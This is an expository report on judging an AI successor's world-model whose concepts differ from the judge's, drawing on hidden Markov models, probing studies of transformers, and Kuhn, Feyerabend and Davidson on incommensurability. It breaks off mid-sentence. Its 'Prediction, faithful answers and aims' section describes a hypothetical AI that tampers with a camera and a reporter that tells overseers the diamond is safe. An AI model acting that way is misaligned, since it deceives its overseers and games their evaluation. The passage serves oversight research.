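# Judging a World-Model Whose Concepts Do Not Map onto One's Own

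## World-models, ontologies and the problem of judging a successor

A world-model is whatever an agent uses to predict its observations. Sometimes an agent has to assess a world-model other than its own. A person may have to approve an AI system that has learned its own way of describing the world, or a robot may have to decide whether to replace its model of the environment with a better one. This is hard when the other model uses concepts that the assessor lacks. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. When the machine switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, it is no longer obvious which states of the new model satisfy the old goal.

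The *judge* is the agent that has to make such an assessment using its own concepts. The *successor* is the world-model being assessed, or the agent that uses it. The successor may replace the judge or simply outperform it.

### What a world-model consists of

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus on what a world-model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The formal core varies less, and consists of a set of possible states, a transition rule and an observation rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the agent's action, $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The observation rule gives the probability of each observation in a given state, $O(o_t\mid s_t)$. The agent never sees the state itself, so it infers the probable state from its observations.

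*OpenWorldLib* (2026) lists a reward model, a rule that scores states and actions, as a further standard ingredient. This report keeps reward out of the definition because two agents can agree on every prediction and still want different things, and a judge needs to be able to notice that.

A world-model's *ontology* is its vocabulary of states, objects, kinds and variables. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016) points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that computer scientists use it more modestly, for the way a particular system represents reality. In the simplest formal case, which de Blanc uses, an ontology consists of a finite list of states, one table of transition probabilities per action and one table of observation probabilities, and these are all that is needed to run it.

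An *observable* is a quantity that both world-models predict and both sides can check, such as a meter reading or the position of a planet in the sky. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a world-model posits to explain observables. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, stress that whether a quantity is observable or latent depends on the observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it remained latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Better instruments can make a latent variable observable, but access to raw data does not always help. In another of their examples, a drone streams its laser-ranging data to a human operator, who receives exactly the same data as the drone but cannot interpret it. The shapes of the surrounding objects are latent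 for both, but the drone guesses them far more accurately.

### The same readings from different latent variables

Two world-models can predict the same observations but have different states. Suppose a rain gauge reads "wet" or "dry" once a day. One model has two states, Rain, which always gives "wet", and Clear, which always gives "dry". A clear day is followed by a rainy one with probability 0.3, and a rainy day by another rainy one with probability 0.6. A rival model splits Rain into Rain-1 and Rain-2, which both give "wet" and have the same chance of leading to Clear as Rain had. Wherever the original model assigns a probability to Rain, the rival assigns a fraction λ of it to Rain-1 and the rest to Rain-2. A clear day therefore leads to them with probabilities 0.3λ and 0.3(1 − λ), which add up to 0.3. Every sequence of readings is exactly as likely under the rival model as under the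 original, for any λ between 0 and 1.

*The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) proves the general result for hidden Markov models, which are world-models without actions. In these models, an unobserved state changes at random with fixed probabilities and emits an observation at each step. Since λ can take any value in a continuous range, there are too many rival models for them all to be one model under different labels. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, call two hidden Markov models output equivalent when they assign the same probability to every finite sequence of observations, so no amount of data from that distribution can tell them apart.

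A case from trained networks is harder to dismiss than the split between Rain-1 and Rain-2, which a judge might call bookkeeping because it has no function. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next position of a planet on a simulated elliptical orbit. Some networks had access to 100 earlier positions and others to only two. The researchers searched the networks' internal numbers for known physical quantities and scored each match by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than always guessing the average. They could read off the parameters of the ellipse from the long-view networks with an R² of about 0.998, and the gravitational force from the short-view networks with an R² of about 0.999. When they looked for either quantity in the other kind of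 network, the R² was only about 0.9. Training on the same planets had produced something like Kepler's geometry in the long-view networks and something like Newton's forces in the short-view ones. The long-view networks made smaller errors over long stretches, so the case only approximates output equivalence.

### Where the judge stands

The judge has its own ontology, the observables, and perhaps access to the successor's internals. We ordinarily learn someone else's ontology by asking. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how AI systems might come to represent the world, notes that this requires the other party to be honest, have a language, and already roughly share one's ontology. Where those conditions fail, the judge can try to examine the successor's internals.

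But the judge looks for concepts it already has. Liu and colleagues concede that their own method works only if the researcher knows beforehand which quantity to search for. A judge who knew Newton's physics but had never thought of fitting ellipses would have found an R² of about 0.9 when searching a long-view network for forces. Because nothing in that figure indicates ellipses, the judge might well have concluded that the network computes forces slightly inaccurately.

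A judge could settle such cases by translating both models into a neutral third vocabulary and comparing them line by line, but no such vocabulary is available. A table of transition probabilities would provide only a shared notation, because its rows have no meanings attached. Philosophers of science call two theories incommensurable when no common vocabulary can express both without loss, though such theories can still be compared.

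In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from a worry they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that models with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures. They observe that communication mostly works anyway. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to search every conceivable way of dividing the world into concepts. This evidence comes from minds with similar brains and surroundings, so it gives some reason for hope about a successor but no guarantee.

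### Prediction, faithful answers and aims

Whether a judge can trust a successor depends on three things: whether the successor predicts well, whether its answers to the judge's questions match what its own world-model implies, and whether it still aims at what the judge cares about. A successor can do well on one of these and badly on another.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. One component predicts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to human evaluators. Suppose the search finds a plan under which the diamond disappears and a tampered camera still shows it in place. The predicted video matches what the camera will show in every pixel. Suppose the owners also add a *reporter*,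 a system trained to answer their questions by reading the predictor's internal state, and ask it whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the reporter has learned to give the answer a person would give after watching the video, it answers "yes", even though the predictor's internal state must reflect the tampering for it to have predicted the video correctly.

Fixing the reporter would not by itself fix the aim. With a faithful reporter, the answer is "no" and the owners can reject the plan, but the search procedure still ranks plans by how good the video looks. The vault is a thought experiment, so it shows that the questions about the reporter and the aim can have different answers, but not how often they do.

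Experiments on small systems show related gaps. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of gravitational force and looked for the formula that best fitted its force estimates. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and in three the force did not depend on distance at all. The network may never have learned a force law that its answers could misrepresent. Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the input format, which put each coordinate into one of 7,000 separate bins with no built-in sign that neighbouring bins were close together. A network that lacks a usable map of distances has no force law on which to base its answers. A judge who gets a wrong answer therefore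 has to ask whether the successor's model contains the right one.

An agent can also succeed at a task even when its world-model predicts poorly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested agents that learn a world-model and use it to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole hinged to a moving cart. They ran each world-model forward on recorded actions and compared its predicted internal states with the states it inferred from what actually happened. Two of the three kinds of agent earned high reward even though these predictions were poor. In the cart task, the predictions of agents that worked from images drifted from the true motion within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. The researchers suggest that other parts of the agent may make up for the faulty model. A judge who looked only at the score would have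 wrongly inferred that the world-model was good.

The questions also differ in what the judge needs to know to answer them. The judge can assess predictions without translating the successor's concepts, because both sides can check the observables. To assess faithfulness, the judge must know which of the successor's states count as "the diamond is on the pedestal". Questions about aims usually require the same knowledge, and they also concern situations that nobody has tested.

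### How two ontologies can differ

In the mildest case, two models have the same states and probabilities and differ only in labels or order. De Blanc requires any translation between ontologies to depend only on structure, not on labels. A judge given an unlabelled table must still find the right matching between the two models' states, and ten states allow more than 3.6 million matchings.

Ontologies also differ in how finely they divide the world. Pärnpuu's example is water, which one model treats as a collection of molecules and a finer one as hydrogen and oxygen atoms in certain arrangements. In simple cases, the two models can be connected by what philosophers call a bridge law, a rule that ties a category of one model to a category of the other. The successor may also be the coarser model. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of Othello games and then had them reconstruct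 the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks seemed to lump together boards that a human player would tell apart.

Two sets of categories may cut across each other, with neither subdividing the other, as forces and ellipses do. Two identical planets that pass through the same point at different speeds feel the same pull from the sun but follow different ellipses, while a single planet stays on its ellipse as the pull on it changes. Since neither the force nor the ellipse can be worked out from the other alone, the judge has to use position and velocity, which determine both.

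Finally, either the judge or the successor may have a concept that the other lacks. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes coming to believe in a new individual from coming to believe in a new class of things. Neptune was only a new individual, because astronomers already had the concept of a planet. Microbes would be a new class to a judge with no concept of them. The course of an epidemic would look largely like chance to that judge, who could not explain a successor's accurate forecasts of it in familiar terms. The successor may also be the one that lacks a concept, as when nothing in its world-model corresponds to a person.

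Real cases mix these kinds. In de Blanc's main example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four locations and then learns that there are five. The middle location of the five belongs to no single one of the original four, so this is not purely a change of grain, although it looks like one.

### Measures and maps

A *probability distribution* assigns each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. A gauge that shows "wet" on nine days out of ten has the distribution (0.9, 0.1).

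*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a distribution, in bits: $H=-\sum p\log_2 p$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the gauge just described has about 0.47, because one can usually guess its reading. The entropy that remains in one variable after one learns another shows how much a translation must lose. If Rain-1 and Rain-2 are equally likely, then learning that the judge's state is Rain leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the successor's state, while learning the successor's state leaves none about the judge's. If the two models differ only in the names of their categories, no entropy remains in either direction, but if their categories cut across each other, some remains in both. Wentworth and Lorell use the remaining entropy to test translatability, since one variable is a function of another if and only if none remains, and approximately a function if little remains.

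The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how much a model's distribution Q differs from the true distribution P: $D(P\|Q)=\sum P\log_2(P/Q)$. If the gauge follows (0.9, 0.1) and a model predicts (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is about 0.53 bits per reading. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.74, so the result depends on which one is treated as true. De Blanc uses sums of such divergences to score a *translation map*, a function, possibly probabilistic, from the states of one world-model to those of another.

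A *utility function* gives each state a number, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. The agent in the corridor wants to stand at the right-hand end, so that location gets 1 and the others get 0. The function is defined on the states of a particular ontology, so an agent that stops believing in those states faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

In a neural network, the counterpart of a state is usually an *activation vector*, the list of numbers the network computes internally for a given input. A tiny network might turn a camera image into (3, 1), while the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues used lists of 768 numbers. A *linear map* turns one vector into another by weighted sums. With weights 2 and −1, the vector (3, 1) becomes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. Liu and colleagues tried to recover a planet's horizontal coordinate from those 768 numbers, and the best linear map reached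 an R² of only about 0.86. A linear map with many outputs can also convert one network's activation vectors into another's, and it is the simplest translation map between two networks that learned separately.

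## What it means for two theories to be incommensurable

Two world-models may have no translation map that preserves everything in both. Philosophers of science have argued about this possibility since 1962, using the word "incommensurable", which they borrowed from geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into each. The side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit. Suppose they did, and that the longest such unit fits q times into the side and p times into the diagonal. By Pythagoras's theorem, p² = 2q², so p is even and equals 2r for some whole number r. Then q² = 2r², so q is even too. A unit twice as long would then also fit a whole number of times into both, which contradicts the choice of the longest.

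The two lengths can still be compared despite this proof. The diagonal is √2 times as long as the side, and √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, because 1.41² is 1.9881 and 1.42² is 2.0164. More decimals narrow the interval as far as one likes. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who did most to make the word "incommensurable" famous, appealed to this fact when readers took him to mean that scientists cannot compare rival theories. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, quotes a 1976 passage in which Kuhn insists that the two lengths can be compared even though they lack a common unit.

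### Kuhn's claim in 1962

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argued that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution always partly talk past each other. One reason is that they disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, many scientists at first rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, an explanation that followers of Aristotle and Descartes demanded of any mechanics. The two sides also use the same words in different senses. Kuhn thought they even see different things. For example, a Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a falling body held back by a string. He described the two sides as working in different worlds, and admitted that he could not explain this further.

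The claim was hard to assess because it combined standards, meanings and perception, and many critics concluded that Kuhn thought science was irrational. Over the next three decades he narrowed it to a claim about concepts and treated standards separately, as values that guide the choice of a theory without determining it. Sankey thinks the final version has little in common with the first, but McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was about local differences from the start. Whichever of them is right, the later version is more useful to a judge because it states a condition under which translation fails.

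### Kinds that may not overlap

Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, confines incommensurability to kind terms, words like "dog", "gold" and "planet" that sort things into kinds. His *no-overlap principle* is that two kind terms can share members only if one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". No dog is also a cat, and if zoologists found one that was, they would have to redraw part of their classification, not just add a word. The reason for the principle is that a kind term carries expectations about how its members behave, so something that belonged to two overlapping kinds could fall under conflicting sets of laws.

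Kuhn's main astronomical example is the word "planet". For followers of Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, the planets were the seven bodies that wander against the fixed stars: the moon, Mercury, Venus, the sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre, they were Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The lists share five bodies, but only Ptolemy's has the sun and the moon, and only Copernicus's has the earth, so neither kind includes the other.

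Suppose a Ptolemaic astronomer wants to add the Copernican sentence "planets travel around the sun" to the old theory. If "planet" keeps its old meaning, which includes the sun, the sentence implies that the sun travels around itself. The astronomer could introduce a second kind term, "planet-C", for the Copernican planets. But Mars would then be both a planet and a planet-C, and the astronomer would have to expect it to circle both the earth and the sun.

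Replacing "planets" with a list of the six bodies avoids the contradiction, but a list implies nothing about a body that is not on it. Astronomers who accepted Uranus as a planet after 1781 expected it to go around the sun because it was a planet. Defining a planet-C as anything that travels around the sun doesn't help either, because the sentence is then true by definition and not a discovery. The astronomer has to give up the old kind "planet" to assert what Copernicus asserted.

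Translation may still be possible case by case. Kuhn borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons, the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat". A French speaker who can see the mat will choose *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette*, but no single French sentence is true in all and only the situations in which the English one is true. Similarly, a reader can convert one astronomer's label into the other's only if they know which heavenly body is in question. For a body picked at random from the eight on the two lists, knowing whether Copernicus would call it a planet leaves an average of about 0.49 bits of uncertainty about Ptolemy's answer. Knowing Ptolemy's answer leaves an average of about 0.76 bits of uncertainty about Copernicus's.

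### Terms that have to be learned together

Words that have changed meaning can still be translatable. As Sankey points out, two words may have swapped meanings, and a phrase can often replace a missing word. Translation becomes difficult when the phrase needs other words that are also missing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. A modern chemist can describe many of the situations in which they used the word, but some of the earlier chemists' descriptions of phlogiston relied on "principle" and "element" in senses that modern chemistry has abandoned. Kuhn argued that one has to learn such words as a set before using any of them.

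Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, describes how physics students learn a set of this kind, the Newtonian terms "force", "mass" and "weight". They already have words for bodies, places and times, and enough mathematics to describe velocity and acceleration. They learn the new terms with almost no use of definitions, from examples that teachers show or describe, and they have to unlearn some habits. Children and Aristotelians think that a thrown stone needs a force to keep it moving and that a falling stone or a spinning top does not. For a Newtonian, forces act in all three cases, and a body moves without force only in a straight line at constant speed. Such motion can be seen directly only in interplanetary space, but Kuhn remembered a lecturer who slid a block of ice across a sheet of glass to suggest it.

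Students then measure forces with a spring balance, which requires Hooke's law, that a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched. They learn "mass" along with Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. The law also gives them a way to find a mass, by dividing a known force by the acceleration it produces. Because students learn what the word means and how bodies move from the same law, Kuhn thought it hopeless to carry the words over into another theory one at a time and leave the laws behind.

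In Kuhn's view, someone who learns the vocabulary of an incommensurable theory becomes bilingual but not a translator. Bilinguals can think and speak in either vocabulary, but they must always remember which one is in use, because a statement made with one set of kinds may mislead someone who uses the other. They may record both vocabularies in a single enlarged dictionary, but they have to keep the added terms apart from the rest. The astronomer, for example, can write "planet" and "planet-C" in the same notebook as long as nobody reasons with both at once.

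### Feyerabend and the two masses

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend introduced a version of incommensurability in 1962. Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalled that his own use of the term had been broader and Feyerabend's claims more sweeping. Feyerabend applied the word only to universal theories, whose principles affect the description of everything. Theories of the planets are not universal, so he did not consider Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories incommensurable. But when two theories are incommensurable in his sense, the difference affects every statement derived from them. The theories are *deductively disjoint*, meaning that neither follows from the other and no prediction of one can logically agree with or contradict a prediction of the other.

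Feyerabend reached this claim in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* through the old theory of impetus, a force inside a thrown body that supposedly keeps it moving. The use of the word "impetus" depended on a law that a constant force produces a constant velocity. In Newton's physics a constant force produces a constant acceleration, so nothing in a Newtonian world could be an impetus. One cannot define the concept in Newton's basic terms or connect it to them by a true statement of fact.

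Mass is the better-known example. For Newton, a body's mass is a fixed amount that is the same for every observer. Relativity, as Feyerabend understood it, gives a body a rest mass $m_0$ and a relative mass that grows with its speed $v$:

$$m=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At 60 percent of the speed of light the relative mass is 1.25 times the rest mass. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the earth in its orbit, it is larger by only five parts in a billion. Textbooks conclude that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's when speeds are low. Feyerabend and Kuhn both denied it. In their view, what follows is a set of equations that look like Newton's but are about Einstein's quantity, which happens to have almost the same value. Physicists today usually reserve "mass" for the rest mass, but this does not remove the difference. A helium nucleus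 has about 0.75 percent less mass than the two protons and two neutrons that form it, which is impossible if mass is a conserved quantity of matter.

Feyerabend inferred that relativity can neither explain the successes of Newton's theory by deducing them nor refute that theory by contradicting it. Sankey (2006) notes in *Incommensurability* that the philosopher Dudley Shapere asked defenders of incommensurability how two such theories can be rivals. Feyerabend answered that they conflict in their basic principles, since a world in which mass is absolute cannot also be one in which it varies with speed. He held that experiments could still favour one theory over the other.

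The inference also assumes that a theory fixes the meaning of every word in its predictions, which is hard to believe. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could compare their predicted positions for Mars directly, because the angle at which Mars appears in the sky does not depend on what "planet" means. Feyerabend himself allowed that two incommensurable theories may interpret numerically identical results. A judge can compare those numbers whatever each side thinks they measure. Two terms with different meanings may also refer to the same thing, and then claims about it can conflict.

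### Davidson on total failure of translation

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that talk of different conceptual schemes was either unintelligible or less exciting than it sounded. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) begins with total failure of translation, in which no significant part of one language can be translated into the other.

He starts by treating a conceptual scheme as a language, or a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. Two people then have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. Kuhn rejected this. He thought of a conceptual scheme as a mental capacity that one must have before one can have beliefs, and he supposed that animals have it too. A world-model is closer to Kuhn's idea, since a table of transition probabilities contains no sentences. But those who claim that translation can fail completely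 still have to explain how anyone could recognise a wholly alien scheme as a scheme.

Davidson argues that two conceptual schemes cannot differ so much that no translation between them is possible. If we could translate none of a supposed language, we would need some other sign that it is a language. He finds two candidates in the literature: its scheme *organises* the world or our experience, or it *fits* them.

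He argues against the first that only something with parts can be organised. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. To claim that aliens organise the world differently, we must pick out the things they organise, which means we share at least some objects with them. Kuhn agrees, and holds that two vocabularies must overlap in major ways, or nobody could get from one to the other.

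Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so a wholly alien scheme that fit the evidence would be largely true but untranslatable. He then uses a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that we do not understand truth apart from translation. Under this test, a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence of that language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the quoted sentence into the theorist's language. Without a translation, we cannot complete the statement, so we do not understand what it would be for the alien sentence to be true.

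This step depends on which language counts as the theorist's. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, argues that translation fails between the special vocabularies of two theories, and that a natural language like English can contain both. A historian who has learned phlogiston chemistry can write that "phlogiston escapes from burning wood" is true if and only if phlogiston escapes from burning wood. The right-hand side uses the old word in its old sense, because the historian's English now includes it. Tarski's test requires only a language that the theorist understands, and the theorist can add words to that language that modern chemistry lacks. This does not show that translation could fail totally, because the historian could learn the old words only by starting from many shared ones.

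Davidson also remarks that Kuhn describes the science of the past very well in the language of the present, which suggests that it was translatable. Hilary Putnam argued more bluntly that it is incoherent to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Melogno (2020) examines the distinction between interpretation and translation that Kuhn drew in 1983 in answer to both critics. Sankey defends a similar distinction. Translation is a relation between two languages and requires that the second can express what is said in the first, while understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Children understand their first language without having another to translate it into. A historian can use modern English to teach an old term, by describing the situations in which people applied it, without translating it.

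Davidson considers another way translation could fail totally. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. Our only evidence would be our translation of what they said. A judge who relied on an intermediate system's report about a successor would have the same problem.

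### Davidson on partial failure

Davidson treats partial failure of translation separately, because the part we can translate gives us a way to describe the rest. In his argument, the basic evidence for understanding any speaker is which sentences they accept as true, and in what circumstances. But whether they accept a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the small rear mast stands, so the friend has either misjudged the mast's position or uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch.

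Because we cannot work out what a speaker believes independently of what their words mean, Davidson concludes that we must begin by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Some disagreements will remain. We can attribute each to a difference in beliefs or in concepts, and Davidson claims that no general principle or evidence can force us to choose one explanation over the other. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that others have radically different concepts.

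Sankey argues that charity, the assumption that speakers are mostly right, does not require translation, because a learner can make this assumption before being able to express what the speakers say in familiar words. He also thinks charity is a bad policy for scientific theories, since most of them have turned out to be false. He thinks historians should instead assume that past scientists were rational given the evidence they had. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than it seems, because Davidson already allows for errors that can be explained, and a historian has to know what scientists observed to judge whether they responded rationally to the evidence. Some agreement about observables is therefore still necessary.

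Maximising agreement is especially risky when the successor knows more than the judge. In the diamond example, the judge believes the camera, so the charitable interpretation would wrongly attribute to the successor the belief that the diamond is still in place.

Davidson's main dispute with Kuhn is over his claim that nothing can separate a difference of concept from a difference of belief. Kuhn's no-overlap principle is meant to separate them. If the friend uses "yawl" for ketches, swapping the words "yawl" and "ketch" resolves the disagreement, but no such swap works for "planet". Davidson could answer that the Ptolemaic astronomers had our concept of a planet and false beliefs about what falls under it. But on that reading they were wrong about the most elementary examples, which goes against the principle of charity. It is more charitable to take their word to mean "body that wanders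 against the fixed stars", because they were then right about all seven bodies they called planets.

That reading also weakens Kuhn's case somewhat, since the phrase is in plain English and is nearly a translation. "Planet" shows why one cannot add a kind to a theory that already has an overlapping one, but it is a less convincing example of something that no language can express in other words. Phlogiston and the Newtonian cluster are stronger examples, because the phrases used to explain their terms contain other terms from the same cluster.

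Davidson allows that translation can break down locally. He says we can make sense of such failures against a background of successful translation, and objects only to describing them as radically different schemes. Kuhn came to say that no two vocabularies are wholly different. So they disagree more about how to describe partial failure than about what happens when it occurs.

### What a judge would have to do

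A judge could not discover that one world-model is totally untranslatable into another. A judge who cannot interpret an activation vector does not know whether it encodes an alien concept or nothing at all. And if the successor predicts any of the observables, the two world-models already have something in common, so the failure is not total.

Feyerabend's version is still useful as a caution against inferring shared concepts from matching numbers. A judge and a successor may agree on a quantity to eight decimal places and still mean different things by it. Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass, for example, differ but give values that match this closely at the speed of the earth. The difference becomes measurable only at much higher speeds or with much finer instruments. Agreement over the range the judge has tested is therefore weak evidence that the two share a concept or will agree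 outside that range.

Kuhn's later version of incommensurability holds up best, but it also demands the most in practice. The judge has to find the clusters of concepts that resist translation and learn each cluster as a whole, including the regularities that connect its members, starting from the vocabulary both sides share. The students Kuhn described had teachers who already used the words correctly, whereas a successor may be the only competent user of its own vocabulary, and the judge can check its examples only where they involve observables. Kuhn believed that a speaker of one language can, with enough imagination and effort, understand anything said in another. But his evidence came from people interpreting other people, so it doesn't guarantee that a person could learn the concepts of a very different mind.

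Even a judge who learned the successor's vocabulary would still have questions in the old one. "Is the diamond on its pedestal?" may have no equivalent among the successor's kinds. The judge might still answer it case by case, as a French speaker picks the right word for each mat, and that could be enough to approve a single plan. A general rule for the successor to follow is harder to write, because it has to cover cases that nobody has looked at yet.

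## What survives when one scientific theory replaces another

Scientists have often replaced one ontology with another and kept much of what they knew. Someone who holds the new theory can ask how much of the old one was right, while someone who still holds the old theory can ask how much of the new one they recognise. Philosophers have looked for continuity in what the old terms referred to, in the equations, and in the numerical results on which the two theories agree under special conditions.

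### One word for two masses

Kuhn thought that being fixed in place was part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by "earth", but both sides were clearly talking about the ground they stood on. Sankey argues in *Incommensurability and Theory Change* that referring to some of the same things in this way is enough to make two theories rivals, even if neither can be translated into the other.

Newton's word "mass" is a harder case, because it might refer to either rest mass or relativistic mass, which is a body's total energy divided by $c^2$. In Newton's theory, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass fits only the first of these claims, and rest mass fits only the second. In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field concluded that no fact settles which of the two Newton's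 followers were talking about, and he said that their word *partially denoted* both.

Field counts a sentence as true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The earth has more mass than the moon" is true. "The mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts" is neither, because it holds for relativistic mass but not for rest mass. Suppose two balls, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, fly apart in opposite directions at 60 percent of the speed of light. Each has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. The pair as a whole is at rest, so its rest mass and its relativistic mass are both 2.5 kilograms. The balls' relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kilograms, but their rest masses add up to only 2.

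Newtonians can write the second law as "force is the rate at which mass times velocity changes" or as "force is mass times acceleration", and they treat the two as equivalent because they take mass to be constant. In relativity, the first version is true of relativistic mass but false of rest mass, and the second is false of both. For example, speeding up a body that is already moving at 60 percent of the speed of light takes a force of about 1.95 times its rest mass times the acceleration, but using its relativistic mass in the second version gives only 1.25 times that product. A follower of Einstein can therefore recover many of Newton's statements, but neither reading of "mass" makes them all true. The first version of the law requires relativistic mass, while the claim that mass is constant requires rest mass.

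*Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) presents the simplest alternative, which is that Newton's word "mass" refers to rest mass and Newton was wrong to think that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. *On the concept of relativistic mass* (2007) traces physicists' present preference for this sense partly to particle physicists, who needed no other kind of mass and shortened "proper mass" to "mass" for convenience. Einstein had also advised using rest mass alone. But a convenient twentieth-century usage is weak evidence about what Newton's followers referred to. Total energy divided by $c^2$ is still a quantity in relativity, whatever physicists call it, and multiplying it by velocity still gives the momentum.

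### Priestley's new air

Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that a single expression may refer to different things on different occasions. His example comes from the dispute between the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier. Priestley heated a red powder, the calx of mercury, with a burning lens and obtained mercury and a gas. The gas was good to breathe, and things burned better in it than in ordinary air. Priestley believed metals contain phlogiston and calxes do not, so the calx must have absorbed phlogiston from the air as it turned into mercury. He therefore concluded that the gas was air without its phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier thought the gas had come out of the calx, and later named it oxygen.

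Sankey explains in *Translation Failure Between Theories* that Priestley could fix what "dephlogisticated air" referred to in two ways. If he pointed to a vessel of the gas, the phrase referred to oxygen. If he meant whatever remains when phlogiston leaves the air, it referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. Kitcher uses *reference potential* for the set of ways a community can fix what a term refers to. A modern chemist can use this idea to sort Priestley's statements. For example, "Dephlogisticated air is good to breathe" is true if Priestley was talking about the gas in the vessel.

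Sankey objects that this does not amount to a translation. A French translator may use *rive* for one occurrence of "bank" and *banque* for another because the English word has two unrelated meanings. Priestley's phrase had only one meaning, and he used it when he pointed to the vessel because he believed the gas inside was air without phlogiston. That belief also explained why things burned so well in the gas, since air without phlogiston would have room to absorb it. A chemist who writes "oxygen" in some places and "air without phlogiston" in others breaks the connection this explanation depended on. Even pointing to the gas required a category for it, which for Priestley was a kind of air, which he considered an element, and for Lavoisier was a distinct element in gaseous form.

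Sankey's objection succeeds against Kitcher's claim to translate Priestley, but it is weaker against the comparison of theories, because Sankey accepts that shared reference is enough for that. A modern chemist can still find out which of Priestley's statements were true, though Priestley's reasons for them are harder to recover.

Kitcher's approach also needs an explanation of why "phlogiston" itself refers to nothing. Oxygen was present whenever Priestley saw something burn, so if a word referred to whatever causes people to use it, "phlogiston" might have been an early name for oxygen. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, compares the word to "Jack the Ripper". The police used that name for whoever committed a series of murders, and if each victim had had a different killer, the name would have referred to nobody. Similarly, chemists used "phlogiston"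 for the substance that escapes during combustion, and no such substance exists.

This answer depends on how the description is worded. In Lavoisier's own theory, a weightless substance of heat, which he called caloric, did escape from a fire. Sankey therefore adds to the description that phlogiston had to be in the fuel beforehand and that its escape had to be the burning itself. Without a principled way to choose among descriptions, rescuing old theories becomes too easy. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* raises this problem for a version of partial reference on which a term can refer through any of several descriptions. If nobody can tell which descriptions fix reference and which ones speakers merely associate with the term, past theories come out true a priori.

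### Fresnel's equations without the ether

Even when a theory's main substance turns out not to exist, its equations may survive. In the 1820s, the physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. He believed that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that filled all of space. Let $i$ be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and $r$ the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass. Apart from a choice of sign, the amplitude of the reflected light, as a fraction of the incoming amplitude, is

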